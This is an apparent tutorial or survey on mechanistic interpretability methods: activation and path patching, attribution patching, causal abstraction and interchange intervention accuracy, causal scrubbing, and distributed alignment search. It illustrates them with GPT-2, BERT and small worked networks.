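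*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used noise to study how GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle". The researchers added noise to the subject's name in 1,000 factual statements, then restored activations from the clean run. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs 1.6.

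"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject while processing the last token of the subject's name. To test this, the researchers changed the weights of one such layer so that the model would give a new answer, for example placing the Space Needle in Paris. The edits worked and often carried over to paraphrases.

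Later work weakened both the localization claim and its connection to editing. Zhang and Nanda replaced the noise with swaps between similar subjects, and the clear peak in the middle layers mostly disappeared. Across several settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. They also examined restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at once. In the original setting, this produced peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects, so the peaks partly reflected interactions between layers. Swaps gave the sharper result for some arithmetic tasks, so they don't conclude that noise always exaggerates the peak.

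In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and found that edits did not work best where tracing found the strongest effect. At layer 6, the default for editing, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

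A successful edit at a layer is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored there. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the related point that activation patching identifies where information takes effect during a run, but the weights that produce that information may be elsewhere.

### Path patching and the indirect object circuit

Patching a head changes everything downstream, so the result does not show whether the head acts on the output directly or through other heads. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen receiver. In Wang and colleagues' version, the researcher gives a head its source value, holds all other heads at their base values, and records the input the receiver would get. The researcher then runs the model on the base input again, replaces the receiver's input with the recorded one, and recomputes everything after the receiver.

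If the receiver is the final logits, the result is the head's direct effect on the output. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures this more simply, by swapping the component's contribution to the residual stream just before the output, and treats the rest of the component's total effect as indirect. "Direct" means something different in mediation analysis, where the direct effect is the part that bypasses the component.

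Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output in the indirect object task. They first found three "name mover" heads in late layers, which attend to the indirect object and copy its name. Next they found four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and earlier heads that detect the repetition. Two other heads consistently make the right answer less likely. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and its main steps correspond to a simple rule: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other.

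To test the circuit, they replaced the outputs of all heads outside it with averages. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. They also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, since a complete circuit should respond as the model does. Removing random sets of heads caused only small differences between the two, but a deliberate search found sets that caused differences of up to 3.09. The circuit therefore reproduced most of the behaviour but left out some of what the model could use to produce it.

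The circuit did suggest a way to make the model fail. Because the circuit relies on repetition to rule out the subject, the researchers added a sentence that repeated the indirect object's name as well. The share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%. An extra mention of the subject caused no such rise, so the longer text alone was not responsible. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

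In the same circuit, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object when the sentence is clean. Zhang and Nanda found that adding noise at the second mention of the subject split this attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the four steering heads brought back the full logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise apparently disrupted more than the information those heads carry.

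### Estimating many patches from a gradient

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each one separately at 15 token positions takes 2,160 patched runs. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. As Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, explain, it treats the measure $M$ as a linear function of each activation. With $f(b)$ and $f(s)$ as an activation's values on the base and the source, the estimated effect of the patch is

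$$\Delta M \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial f(b)} \cdot \big(f(s)-f(b)\big).$$

The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in the activation, and the formula assumes that this rate holds all the way to the source value, which may be false. If the activation feeds a node that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the node is off on the base input, the gradient through it is zero. The estimate then misses the node's contribution even if the real patch would switch it on. Attribution patching is therefore better for choosing candidates than for confirming them.

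### Compensation and interaction

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had taken over. The researchers selected the eight with the largest direct effect after the removal and called them backup name movers, although only four closely resembled the originals. They suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, had made the model robust to such losses.

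When a researcher removes an important component, other components can compensate and make it look unimportant. They usually replace only part of its contribution, so the removal can still have a visible effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components replaced about 70% of the lost contribution.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, treat compensation as one case of a more general problem: a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. Suppose the head in the worked case, which adds 3.0 to the logit difference when restored to the corrupted run, lowers it by only 0.5, from 3.0 to 2.5, when corrupted in the clean run. The interaction is the difference between these effects:

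$$\text{interaction} = \text{noising effect} - \text{denoising effect} = 0.5 - 3.0 = -2.5.$$

A negative value means that the head matters less when everything else is working.

The leading name mover in GPT-2 small behaves much like this. Restoring it has an effect of 2.575 and corrupting it has an effect of 0.294, so it ranks first among the heads by restoring and twelfth by corrupting, and neither ranking is simply the correct one. The heads that detect repetition show the opposite pattern. They work only in combination with others, so restoring one alone does almost nothing, but corrupting one in a clean run does measurable damage.

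How far the two rankings diverge depends partly on the inputs. When the corrupted sentence only swapped the names, the rankings' correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.919. With three unrelated names, it was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction cannot exceed the product of three quantities: how much the component's output changes between the two inputs, how much everything that bypasses the component changes, and how sharply the downstream computation curves. This helps explain why the effects of attention heads were nearly additive in the gender-bias study, where the inputs differed by a single pronoun. But closely matched inputs can also hide heads, since all four in one of the repetition-detecting classes would drop out of the top 26 if the names were only swapped.

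Their results also complicate the account of the backup heads. Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, so they don't compensate when the name movers are removed. Another backup head does compensate, and its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31.

Groups of heads also interact in a way that no test of single heads would have predicted. Removing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from removing only the 26 in the circuit. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is missing.

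### Patching models that read misleading code

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, used patching to study what a language model does when a program's comments or names contradict its code. They wrote three versions of each of 45 short Python functions: one in which the code and its description agreed, one with the description changed (for example, from "even" to "odd"), and one with the code changed. The changes kept the number of tokens the same, so they could copy activations between corresponding positions.

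The researchers asked four open-weight models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to predict a function's output and to write tests for it. Descriptions that conflicted with the function made the answers significantly less accurate, and all four models often followed the misleading description. They then patched the residual stream at each layer and position, in both directions between the matching and conflicting versions.

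When the models predicted outputs, patches had the most influence at the changed words in early layers, near the end of the prompt in late layers, and at a few tokens in between in middle layers. When the models wrote tests, there were also influential positions in the text they had generated, just before the expected values.

This narrows down where to look for the conflict's influence on the answer, but it doesn't show what the few tokens in the middle layers carry. They could carry the meaning of the comment, a partial result from the code, or a signal that the two disagree. The experiment can't distinguish between these because replacing the entire residual stream at a position replaces all of them together.

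### What a successful patch leaves open

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that patching supports a causal claim only under assumptions that researchers rarely state, such as that the patched components cover all the relevant pathways, that the patch does not activate dormant pathways, and that the measure captures the property of interest. None of the ten papers they examined in detail had a section stating such assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately, so the count does not show how common the omission is.

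Even if all three assumptions hold, a patch shows only that an activation matters, not which variable it carries or how the network uses it. In the loan example, the refused applicant had an income of 3,000, debts of 1,200 and an instalment of 500, which left less than the required 1,500. A source applicant with the same figures except debts of 900 is approved. Patching the hidden node from the second applicant's run into the first's changes the refusal to an approval in both loan networks. The node carries a spare income of 2,100 in one network and total outgoings of 1,400 in the other, but either value leaves 1,600, so the node matters equally in both by any of the measures above.

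Patching from a different source applicant distinguishes the networks, as setting the node to 2,200 by hand would. This applicant has the same income, but debts of 900 and an instalment of 900. If the node carries spare income, its value is 2,100 and the patched network approves. If it carries total outgoings, its value is 1,800 and the patched network refuses. The researcher needs a causal model that specifies what the node might represent, and what the output should then be, to know that this pair of applicants is worth testing.

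## Stating a causal model and testing it by interchange interventions

In the loan example, one pair of applicants distinguished the two networks because the two causal models predicted different outputs for the patched run. An interchange intervention test applies the same idea to many pairs of inputs.

### The steps of a test

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* introduces the method with a network that adds three numbers and has one hidden layer of three nodes.

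1. Write the hypothesis as a causal model. Here the network might add the first two numbers to get a subtotal, $S_1$, keep the third number separately as $w$, and then add $S_1$ and $w$.
2. State the alignment, which says what part of the network corresponds to each variable. Suppose the first hidden node carries $S_1$.
3. Choose a base input and a source input, and carry out the same interchange intervention in both systems. In the causal model, run the base with $S_1$ fixed to its value on the source. In the network, run the base with the first hidden node fixed to its value on the source.
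4. Compare the two outputs.
5. Repeat with other pairs of inputs, and with the causal model's other variables.

If the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 10, 20, 30, the subtotal on the source is 30, so the causal model predicts a patched output of 30 + 3 = 33. If the node instead carries the sum of the last two numbers, the patched network outputs 1 + 50 = 51. Both hypotheses give 6 for the base and 60 for the source, so unpatched runs cannot distinguish them.

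In the network, step 3 is ordinary activation patching, but here the causal model predicts what the patched output should be, including when it should stay the same.

Geiger and colleagues show that mediation analysis corresponds to a simple causal model, with an input, a mediator and an output in a chain. If a layer's indirect effect equals the total effect for every pair of inputs, that chain describes the network correctly. But the mediator is the layer's activations themselves, so the model does not include an interpretation of them. Removing a component corresponds to a causal model with a yes-or-no variable for whether the component is intact. Removing it can show that the network uses the component, but not how.

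### When a causal model abstracts a network

Causal abstraction is the relation that these tests look for. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state its central condition as

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

- $\mathcal{L}$ is the low-level system, here the network, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the high-level causal model.
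- $i$ is an intervention on the network, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network with that intervention in place.
- Run computes the value of every variable.
- $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the causal model.
- $\tau$ translates a complete state of the network, with all its activations, into a complete state of the causal model.

The equation requires two procedures to give the same result for every intervention that $\omega$ can translate. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention and then runs the causal model.

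In a constructive abstraction, both translations come from an alignment. The alignment assigns each variable $X$ of the causal model a group of network variables, $\Pi_X$, and a function $\pi_X$ that turns the values in the group into a value of $X$. The groups cannot overlap, and some activations may belong to none of them. The translation $\tau$ applies all the functions $\pi_X$ to a state of the network, and $\omega$ applies them to the values that an intervention sets. An intervention on only part of a group has no translation, so the equation does not cover it.

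A researcher who has chosen the groups can construct the functions for the hidden variables instead of guessing them, using a procedure that Geiger and colleagues describe. The researcher runs the network on an input, records the activations in the group aligned with $X$, and maps them to the value $X$ takes when the causal model runs on the same input. If two inputs produce the same activations in the group but different values of $X$, no such function exists, and the causal model is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

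The procedure defines the translation $\pi_X$ only for activations that some input produces, so the test copies activations from a source run instead of setting them to arbitrary numbers.

### A network small enough to check completely

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a network of 13 variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and an output. Write $\text{ReLU}(n)$ for $\max(0,n)$, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For inputs of 0 or 1, the first hidden layer computes

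$$\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), & h_2 &= \text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\\
h_3 &= \text{ReLU}(x_3-x_4), & h_4 &= \text{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).
\end{aligned}$$

Let $a = h_1+h_2 = |x_1-x_2|$ and $b = h_3+h_4 = |x_3-x_4|$. The second hidden layer computes $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$, $\text{ReLU}(b-a)$, $a$ and $b$. The output adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

$$Y = |a-b| - 0.99(a+b).$$

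The network answers 1 when $Y \le 0$ and 0 otherwise. There are four cases.

| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $x_3$ and $x_4$ | $a$ | $b$ | $Y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different | equal | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| equal | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 1 |

The output unit also replaces negative numbers with zero, so −1.98 becomes 0 and the answer is still 1. The factor is 0.99 because a factor of 1 would also make $Y$ zero in the two middle rows, and the network's answer would be 1 for every input.

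The network therefore outputs 1 when both pairs match or neither does. Psychologists use this task, with shapes or faces instead of bits, to study whether children and animals can recognize a relation between relations. Circuits $M$ and $M'$ from the discussion of perturbation both produce the network's output on all sixteen inputs. $M$ compares the first bit with the second and the third with the fourth, while $M'$ compares the first with the third and the second with the fourth.

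To test the circuits, we align the first gate of each with $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the second gate with $h_3$ and $h_4$. Using 0000 as the base input and 1010 as the source input, we then replace the first gate's value on the base with its value on the source.

- In the network, the source run gives $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$, and the base run gives $h_3 = h_4 = 0$. So $a = 1$, $b = 0$, and $Y = |1-0| - 0.99(1+0) = 0.01$. The patched network answers 0.
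- In $M$, the first gate on the source is $\text{XNOR}(1,0) = 0$, and the second gate on the base is $\text{XNOR}(0,0) = 1$. The output is $\text{XNOR}(0,1) = 0$, which matches the network.
- In $M'$, the first gate on the source is $\text{XNOR}(1,1) = 1$, and the second gate on the base is $\text{XNOR}(0,0) = 1$. The output is $\text{XNOR}(1,1) = 1$, which doesn't match.

The unpatched network outputs 1 for both 0000 and 1010. A researcher who measured the effect of patching as a fraction of the difference between the two runs' outputs would have no reason to choose this pair, because that difference is zero.

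With sixteen possible bases and sixteen possible sources, there are 256 pairs, and simple algebra covers them all. Write $u_1u_2u_3u_4$ for the base and $s_1s_2s_3s_4$ for the source. After the replacement, the outputs modulo 2 are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{network and } M: &\quad 1 + s_1 + s_2 + u_3 + u_4,\\
M': &\quad 1 + s_1 + s_3 + u_2 + u_4.
\end{aligned}$$

$M$ correctly predicts the patched network's output for all 256 pairs. $M'$ does so only when $s_2 + u_3$ and $s_3 + u_2$ are both even or both odd, which happens for 128 pairs. That is no better than guessing, since the patched network outputs 1 for exactly half the pairs.

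Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the name for these percentages. Geiger and colleagues define it as

$$\text{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\text{Out}(\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i))) = \text{Out}(\text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}))\big]\Big],$$

where Out picks out the output, the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they don't, and $P$ says how often to test each intervention. Here $P$ gives all 256 pairs the same weight.

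A correct causal model can score badly if the researcher aligns it with the wrong units. The table shows the scores when the first gate is aligned with different parts of the hidden layer.

| Causal model | Units aligned with the first gate | Pairs that agree | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 256 | 100% |
| $M'$ | $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 128 | 50% |
| $M$ | $h_1$ only | 176 | 69% |
| $M$ | $h_3$ and $h_4$ | 128 | 50% |

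The third row fails because $h_1$ registers a difference only when $x_1$ is the larger bit. With 0000 as the base and 0100 as the source, $M$ predicts that the output will change to 0. But $h_1$ is zero in both runs, so copying it changes nothing, and the network still outputs 1.

A low score therefore doesn't show whether the causal model or the alignment is wrong. For $M'$, we can tell that the causal model is wrong. Every hidden unit in the network is zero on both 0000 and 1100, but the first gate of $M'$ is 1 on 0000 and 0 on 1100, so no group of hidden units could determine the gate's value.

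Perfect IIA is also a weaker condition than the equation for causal abstraction, because IIA compares only outputs. Suppose a third causal model stored both $x_1$ and $x_2$ in its first variable and compared them later. If that variable were aligned with $h_1$ and $h_2$, the model would score 100%, since the output after an interchange depends only on whether the two bits match. But $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both zero for 00 and for 11, so no function $\pi_X$ can recover both bits from them.

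### How the network simplifies into the circuit

An alignment discards detail. Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment can be broken down into three operations, and turning the network in the worked example into $M$ requires all three.

Marginalization removes variables and connects the variables before them directly to those after. Removing the second hidden layer leaves nine variables, with $Y$ computed from $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ and $h_4$. A variable merge combines several variables into one. Combining $h_1$ with $h_2$, and $h_3$ with $h_4$, leaves seven variables, two of which have pairs of numbers as their values. A value merge treats different values as the same, and applying one here produces exactly circuit $M$. The pair (0, 0) becomes 1, the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) become 0, and the output becomes 1 if $Y \le 0$ and 0 otherwise.

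The operations preserve the network's causal structure only if the distinctions they discard make no difference later. For example, grouping (1, 0) with (0, 0) would combine values that lead to different answers, so the equation would fail.

Discarding the right distinctions can also improve an explanation. Geiger and colleagues use the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Saying that the network in the worked example answered 0 because $h_1$ was 1 is misleading in the same way, because $h_2 = 1$ would have had the same effect. The better explanation is that the first pair differed and the second didn't.

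A network can have several correct abstractions at different levels of detail. Removing every hidden unit leaves a model that goes directly from input to output, which is always an abstraction of the network. LIME's fidelity score tests this kind of model. Geiger and colleagues similarly simplify bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order. Removing the individual comparisons leaves a model of how the list looks after each pass, and further merging leaves one that goes directly from the unsorted list to the sorted one.

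### Perturbation as a special case

If the base and the source are the same input, an interchange intervention changes nothing, because the network's activation and the causal model's variable are set to the values they already had. Geiger and colleagues point out that IIA then equals ordinary input-output accuracy, meaning how often the causal model gives the same output as the network. If the network makes a mistake, the causal model must make the same mistake to count as accurate on that input.

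In the worked network, 16 of the 256 pairs have the same base and source. $M'$ is right for all 16 of them and for 112 (47%) of the other 240. Input perturbations only produce cases like the first 16, so $M'$ satisfies the sensitivity definition for changes to the input, but not the understanding definition.

### Replacing two variables at once

A researcher can also take the values of different variables from different sources, for example the first gate's value from one input and the second gate's from another. In the worked network this gives $16^3 = 4{,}096$ combinations of a base and two sources. Under $M$, the base should make no difference to the output once both gates are replaced, because the inputs affect the output only through the gates. The same is true of the network, since $Y$ depends only on $a$ and $b$.

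Joint replacements can reveal problems that single replacements would miss. For example, a unit added to the network could read the inputs directly and reverse the answer whenever neither pair of hidden units matches them. The unit would have no effect on ordinary inputs or when only one gate is replaced, because at most one pair would then fail to match. $M$ would still score 100% on single replacements, but only 75% on joint ones, because both gates change in a quarter of the combinations. Components of trained networks interact too, as neurons did in the gender-bias study of GPT-2.

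The number of tests grows quickly with the number of possible inputs. Geiger and colleagues also built a larger network for the same task with three shapes instead of two bits, which gives $3^4 = 81$ possible inputs. A full check takes 6,561 replacements for each intermediate variable and 531,441 joint replacements. They wrote code to confirm that the network and the causal model agree on all of them. Researchers can run a full check only when a network has few possible inputs. Otherwise, they have to test a sample.

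### The first tests on language models

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used interchange interventions to study the language model BERT. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second.

They wrote 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where one of the two words is more general. "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants", but not the other way round. Negation reverses this: "The children are not holding plants" implies "The children are not holding flowers". Of the pairs, 1,202 had a "not" that applied to the word that differs, and the other 1,476 didn't.

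A version of BERT trained on a standard set of inference examples got 94.4% of the pairs without negation right but only 2.2% of those with it, apparently because it ignored the "not". After further training on negated pairs, it got 90.0% right on other negated pairs with different substituted words. The researchers considered this weak evidence about how the model worked, since success on new examples does not formally imply any particular internal structure.

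Their causal model had one intermediate variable, which recorded which of the two words was more general. The causal model gave this relation as its answer, or reversed it if the sentences contained "not". The researchers looked for the variable at 36 places in BERT, covering 12 layers at each of three token positions: the two substituted words and a special token at the start of the input.

They first tried probes, small classifiers that learn to read a value from a network's activations. The probes read the word relation accurately at 34 of the 36 places. This did little to narrow the search, because a probe can find information that the network never uses. In the talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger lists probes among the methods unlikely to identify mechanisms.

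Interchange interventions test whether the model uses the information. Suppose the base contains "not" and its second sentence replaces "trees" with "elms", which makes the answer "entailment". In the source, "dogs" replaces "pugs", so the word relation runs in the opposite direction. If the vector at the chosen place carries the relation, copying it from the source into the base should change the answer to "neutral", even though neither sentence in the base is about dogs. Copying from a source with the same relation as the base should leave the answer unchanged.

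After some random trials at all 36 places, the researchers chose the third layer at the substituted word in the second sentence. They ran the intervention there for every pair of examples, about 7 million pairs, and searched for groups of examples within which BERT always matched the causal model. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the interventions had affected the output at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been below $10^{-8}$.

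So the agreement was not an accident, but it was limited. The largest group contains less than 4% of the examples and involves only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the dataset. The paper therefore concludes that BERT "partially" embeds the algorithm. The search may have missed larger groups because it was not exhaustive, it covered only one place in full, and BERT may store the relation in different places for different inputs.

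The 2020 paper acknowledged that its method had no formal grounding yet. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) provided one by connecting interchange interventions to the theory of causal abstraction. It also used a harder inference task with artificial sentence pairs, such as the contradictory pair "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The causal model for this task is a tree that computes the relation between matching words, then between matching phrases such as "stale bread" and "bread", and finally between the whole sentences.

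After training on the task, BERT got about 90% of the test examples right. The interventions showed that it had learned parts of the tree, including a partial representation of the relation between matching phrases. They found no sign of the tree in a simpler network that did worse on the task. This contrast supports the method, because a test that found the tree in every network would not be informative.

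### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and other researchers proposed a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. It also starts from a causal model and an alignment, but the researcher swaps activations that should be interchangeable under the hypothesis and checks whether the network keeps working.

Geiger and colleagues describe the procedure as a recursion that starts at the output and works back to the input. Where one component affects another in the causal model, the researcher replaces the activation with one from a random input that gives the corresponding variable the same value as the base input does. Where the causal model has no such effect, the replacement can come from any input. The researcher then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

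A simplified version for the worked network swaps only the hidden units. On the base 0000, both gates of $M$ are 1. The researcher can therefore take $h_1$ and $h_2$ from any input whose first two bits match, such as 1101, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ from any input whose last two bits match, such as 0100. All four units are still zero, and the network still outputs 1. Swaps chosen this way leave the output unchanged for every base, so $M$ passes.

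Under $M'$, the researcher instead takes $h_1$ and $h_2$ from an input whose first and third bits match, such as 1010. Taking them from 1010 sets $h_1$ to 1 and, if the other two units are zero, changes the answer to 0. Across all permitted swaps, the network keeps its original answer half the time. Scrubbing therefore rejects $M'$ as clearly as the interchange test does.

But the two tests check different things. Causal scrubbing uses the causal model only to choose which inputs to sample from, and never intervenes on it. Changing the last gate of $M$ to an OR gate would leave the scrubbing score at 100%, because the procedure doesn't use that gate. Comparing ordinary outputs would reveal the error, because the altered circuit gives 0 for 1010 and the network gives 1.

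Other errors are harder to find with scrubbing. Suppose two variables in a causal model always have equal values on ordinary inputs. An interchange intervention on one of them can make them differ, and we can then check whether the network behaves as the causal model predicts. Scrubbing keeps each variable at its value on the base input, so it never creates such a case and cannot test the prediction.

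Scrubbing has the advantage of testing the activations that the hypothesis leaves out. It randomizes all of them, so performance should fall if any of them matters. An interchange test leaves activations outside the alignment to be computed as usual, so it can miss an extra pathway, as the single replacements missed the added unit that reversed the answer.

### Training a network to fit a causal model

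A researcher who wants a network to follow a particular causal model can use the interchange test as a training signal. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls this interchange intervention training. The researcher chooses in advance which activations should carry each variable, carries out interchange interventions during training, and adjusts the network's weights so that its patched outputs match those of the causal model. In symbols, training reduces

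$$\sum_{u,s} \text{CE}\big(\text{network's output},\ \text{causal model's output}\big),$$

where both outputs come from the same interchange intervention with base $u$ and source $s$. CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of error that is small when the network gives a high probability to the target answer.

Ordinary training on the worked task does not favor $M$ over $M'$, since both give the same correct answers to all sixteen inputs. Interchange training can favor either one, because the researcher chooses which model sets the targets. For the base 0000 and the source 1010, the target is 0 under $M$ and 1 under $M'$. Training succeeds if it can reach weights that meet these targets without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs.

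"Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks" applied this to the inference task with the bakers. The interchange test had shown that BERT only partly learned to represent the relation between matching phrases, so the researchers hypothesized that training it to represent the relation fully would let it solve the task perfectly.

After such training, a high IIA shows that the network behaves as the researcher specified, at least on the interventions tested. Unlike a high IIA in an ordinary network, it is not evidence about how networks solve the task when they aren't trained this way. The approach had not reached the most capable systems by 2025, when Geiger and colleagues wrote that no state-of-the-art model had an architecture or training objective designed for interpretability.

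Models trained in the ordinary way rarely store a variable in a distinct group of units like $h_1$ and $h_2$. When Geiger and other researchers trained a network on the task with the two pairs, they could not align the tree-shaped algorithm with any groups of hidden units. They found the algorithm only after expressing the activations in rotated coordinates learned from the network.

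## Finding where a network stores a variable

An interchange test requires an alignment, but in a trained network nobody knows in advance which activations store a variable. Researchers often write down the algorithm first and then search the network for its variables, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". Before searching, they have to decide whether to look at single neurons, groups of neurons, or directions that span many neurons.

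### Neurons and directions

The neurons of a transformer are the hidden units of its MLP layers, and each neuron's activation is a single number. A direction is a list of weights $r$, one for each activation in a vector $h$, and the value of $h$ along that direction is the weighted sum $r \cdot h$. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Neurons became unpopular as units for two reasons. First, one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. For example, a neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023), so patching it would change two things at once. Second, a concept can be spread over many neurons, so patching any one of them leaves most of the concept in place. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as its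 own direction, and the directions overlap slightly.

This explanation relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a variable as a position along a direction, or within the space that a few directions span. If the hypothesis holds for a variable, a researcher can read the variable by computing weighted sums of activations and change it by moving the activation vector along those directions. The hypothesis may hold for only some of a network's variables.

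In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. He argued that the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline that cat faces and car fronts share. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main function, 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning.

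*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two inputs with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" for both.

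These findings weaken the first objection to neurons much more than the second. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. So even if every neuron in a network were readable, the network could still spread a variable over hundreds of them.

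Neurons and directions are also closely related. As Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), an MLP neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Many neurons can add vectors that point in similar directions, and a search over directions can find their combined contribution.

### How distributed alignment search works

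Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn these directions from the network. The researcher chooses a variable $X$ in the causal model, a layer and token position in the network, and a number of dimensions $k$. The search then repeats these steps for many pairs of inputs:

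1. Run the network on the source and the base, and record the activation vectors $h_s$ and $h_b$ at the chosen place.
2. Rotate both vectors by multiplying them by an orthogonal matrix $Q$. This describes them in new coordinates without changing any lengths or angles.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back, put it in the network in place of $h_b$, and finish the run.
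5. Compare the output with the one the causal model gives when $X$ takes its source value.
6. Adjust $Q$ by gradient descent to make the two outputs agree more closely.

If $R$ is the matrix whose $k$ columns are the directions for the swapped coordinates, steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$h' = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b).$$

The term in brackets is the difference between source and base along the chosen directions, and the formula adds that difference to the base vector. Everything at right angles to those directions keeps its base value. Training minimizes

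$$\sum_{b,s} \text{CE}\big(\mathcal{N}_{h \leftarrow h'}(b),\ \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the network and $\mathcal{H}$ is the causal model. This is the same cross-entropy loss as in interchange intervention training, but DAS leaves the network's weights alone and changes only the rotation.

A small loan network shows why the rotation can be necessary. Let $s$ be an applicant's spare income and $i$ the instalment, and suppose that two hidden nodes each mix them:

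$$h_1 = 0.8s - 0.6i, \qquad h_2 = 0.6s + 0.8i.$$

The output node computes $1.4h_1 - 0.2h_2$, which equals $s - i$, and approves the loan if the result is at least 1,500. The applicants are the pair that distinguished the two earlier loan networks. The base has a spare income of 1,800 and an instalment of 500, and the source has 2,100 and 900. The network refuses both, but if spare income alone takes its source value, the causal model predicts approval, with 1,600 left over.

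| Swapped from the source | $h_1$, $h_2$ after the swap | Left over | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1,140, 1,480 | 1,300 | refuse |
| $h_1$ | 1,140, 1,480 | 1,300 | refuse |
| $h_2$ | 1,140, 1,980 | 1,200 | refuse |
| both nodes | 1,140, 1,980 | 1,200 | refuse |
| value along (0.8, 0.6) | 1,380, 1,660 | 1,600 | approve |

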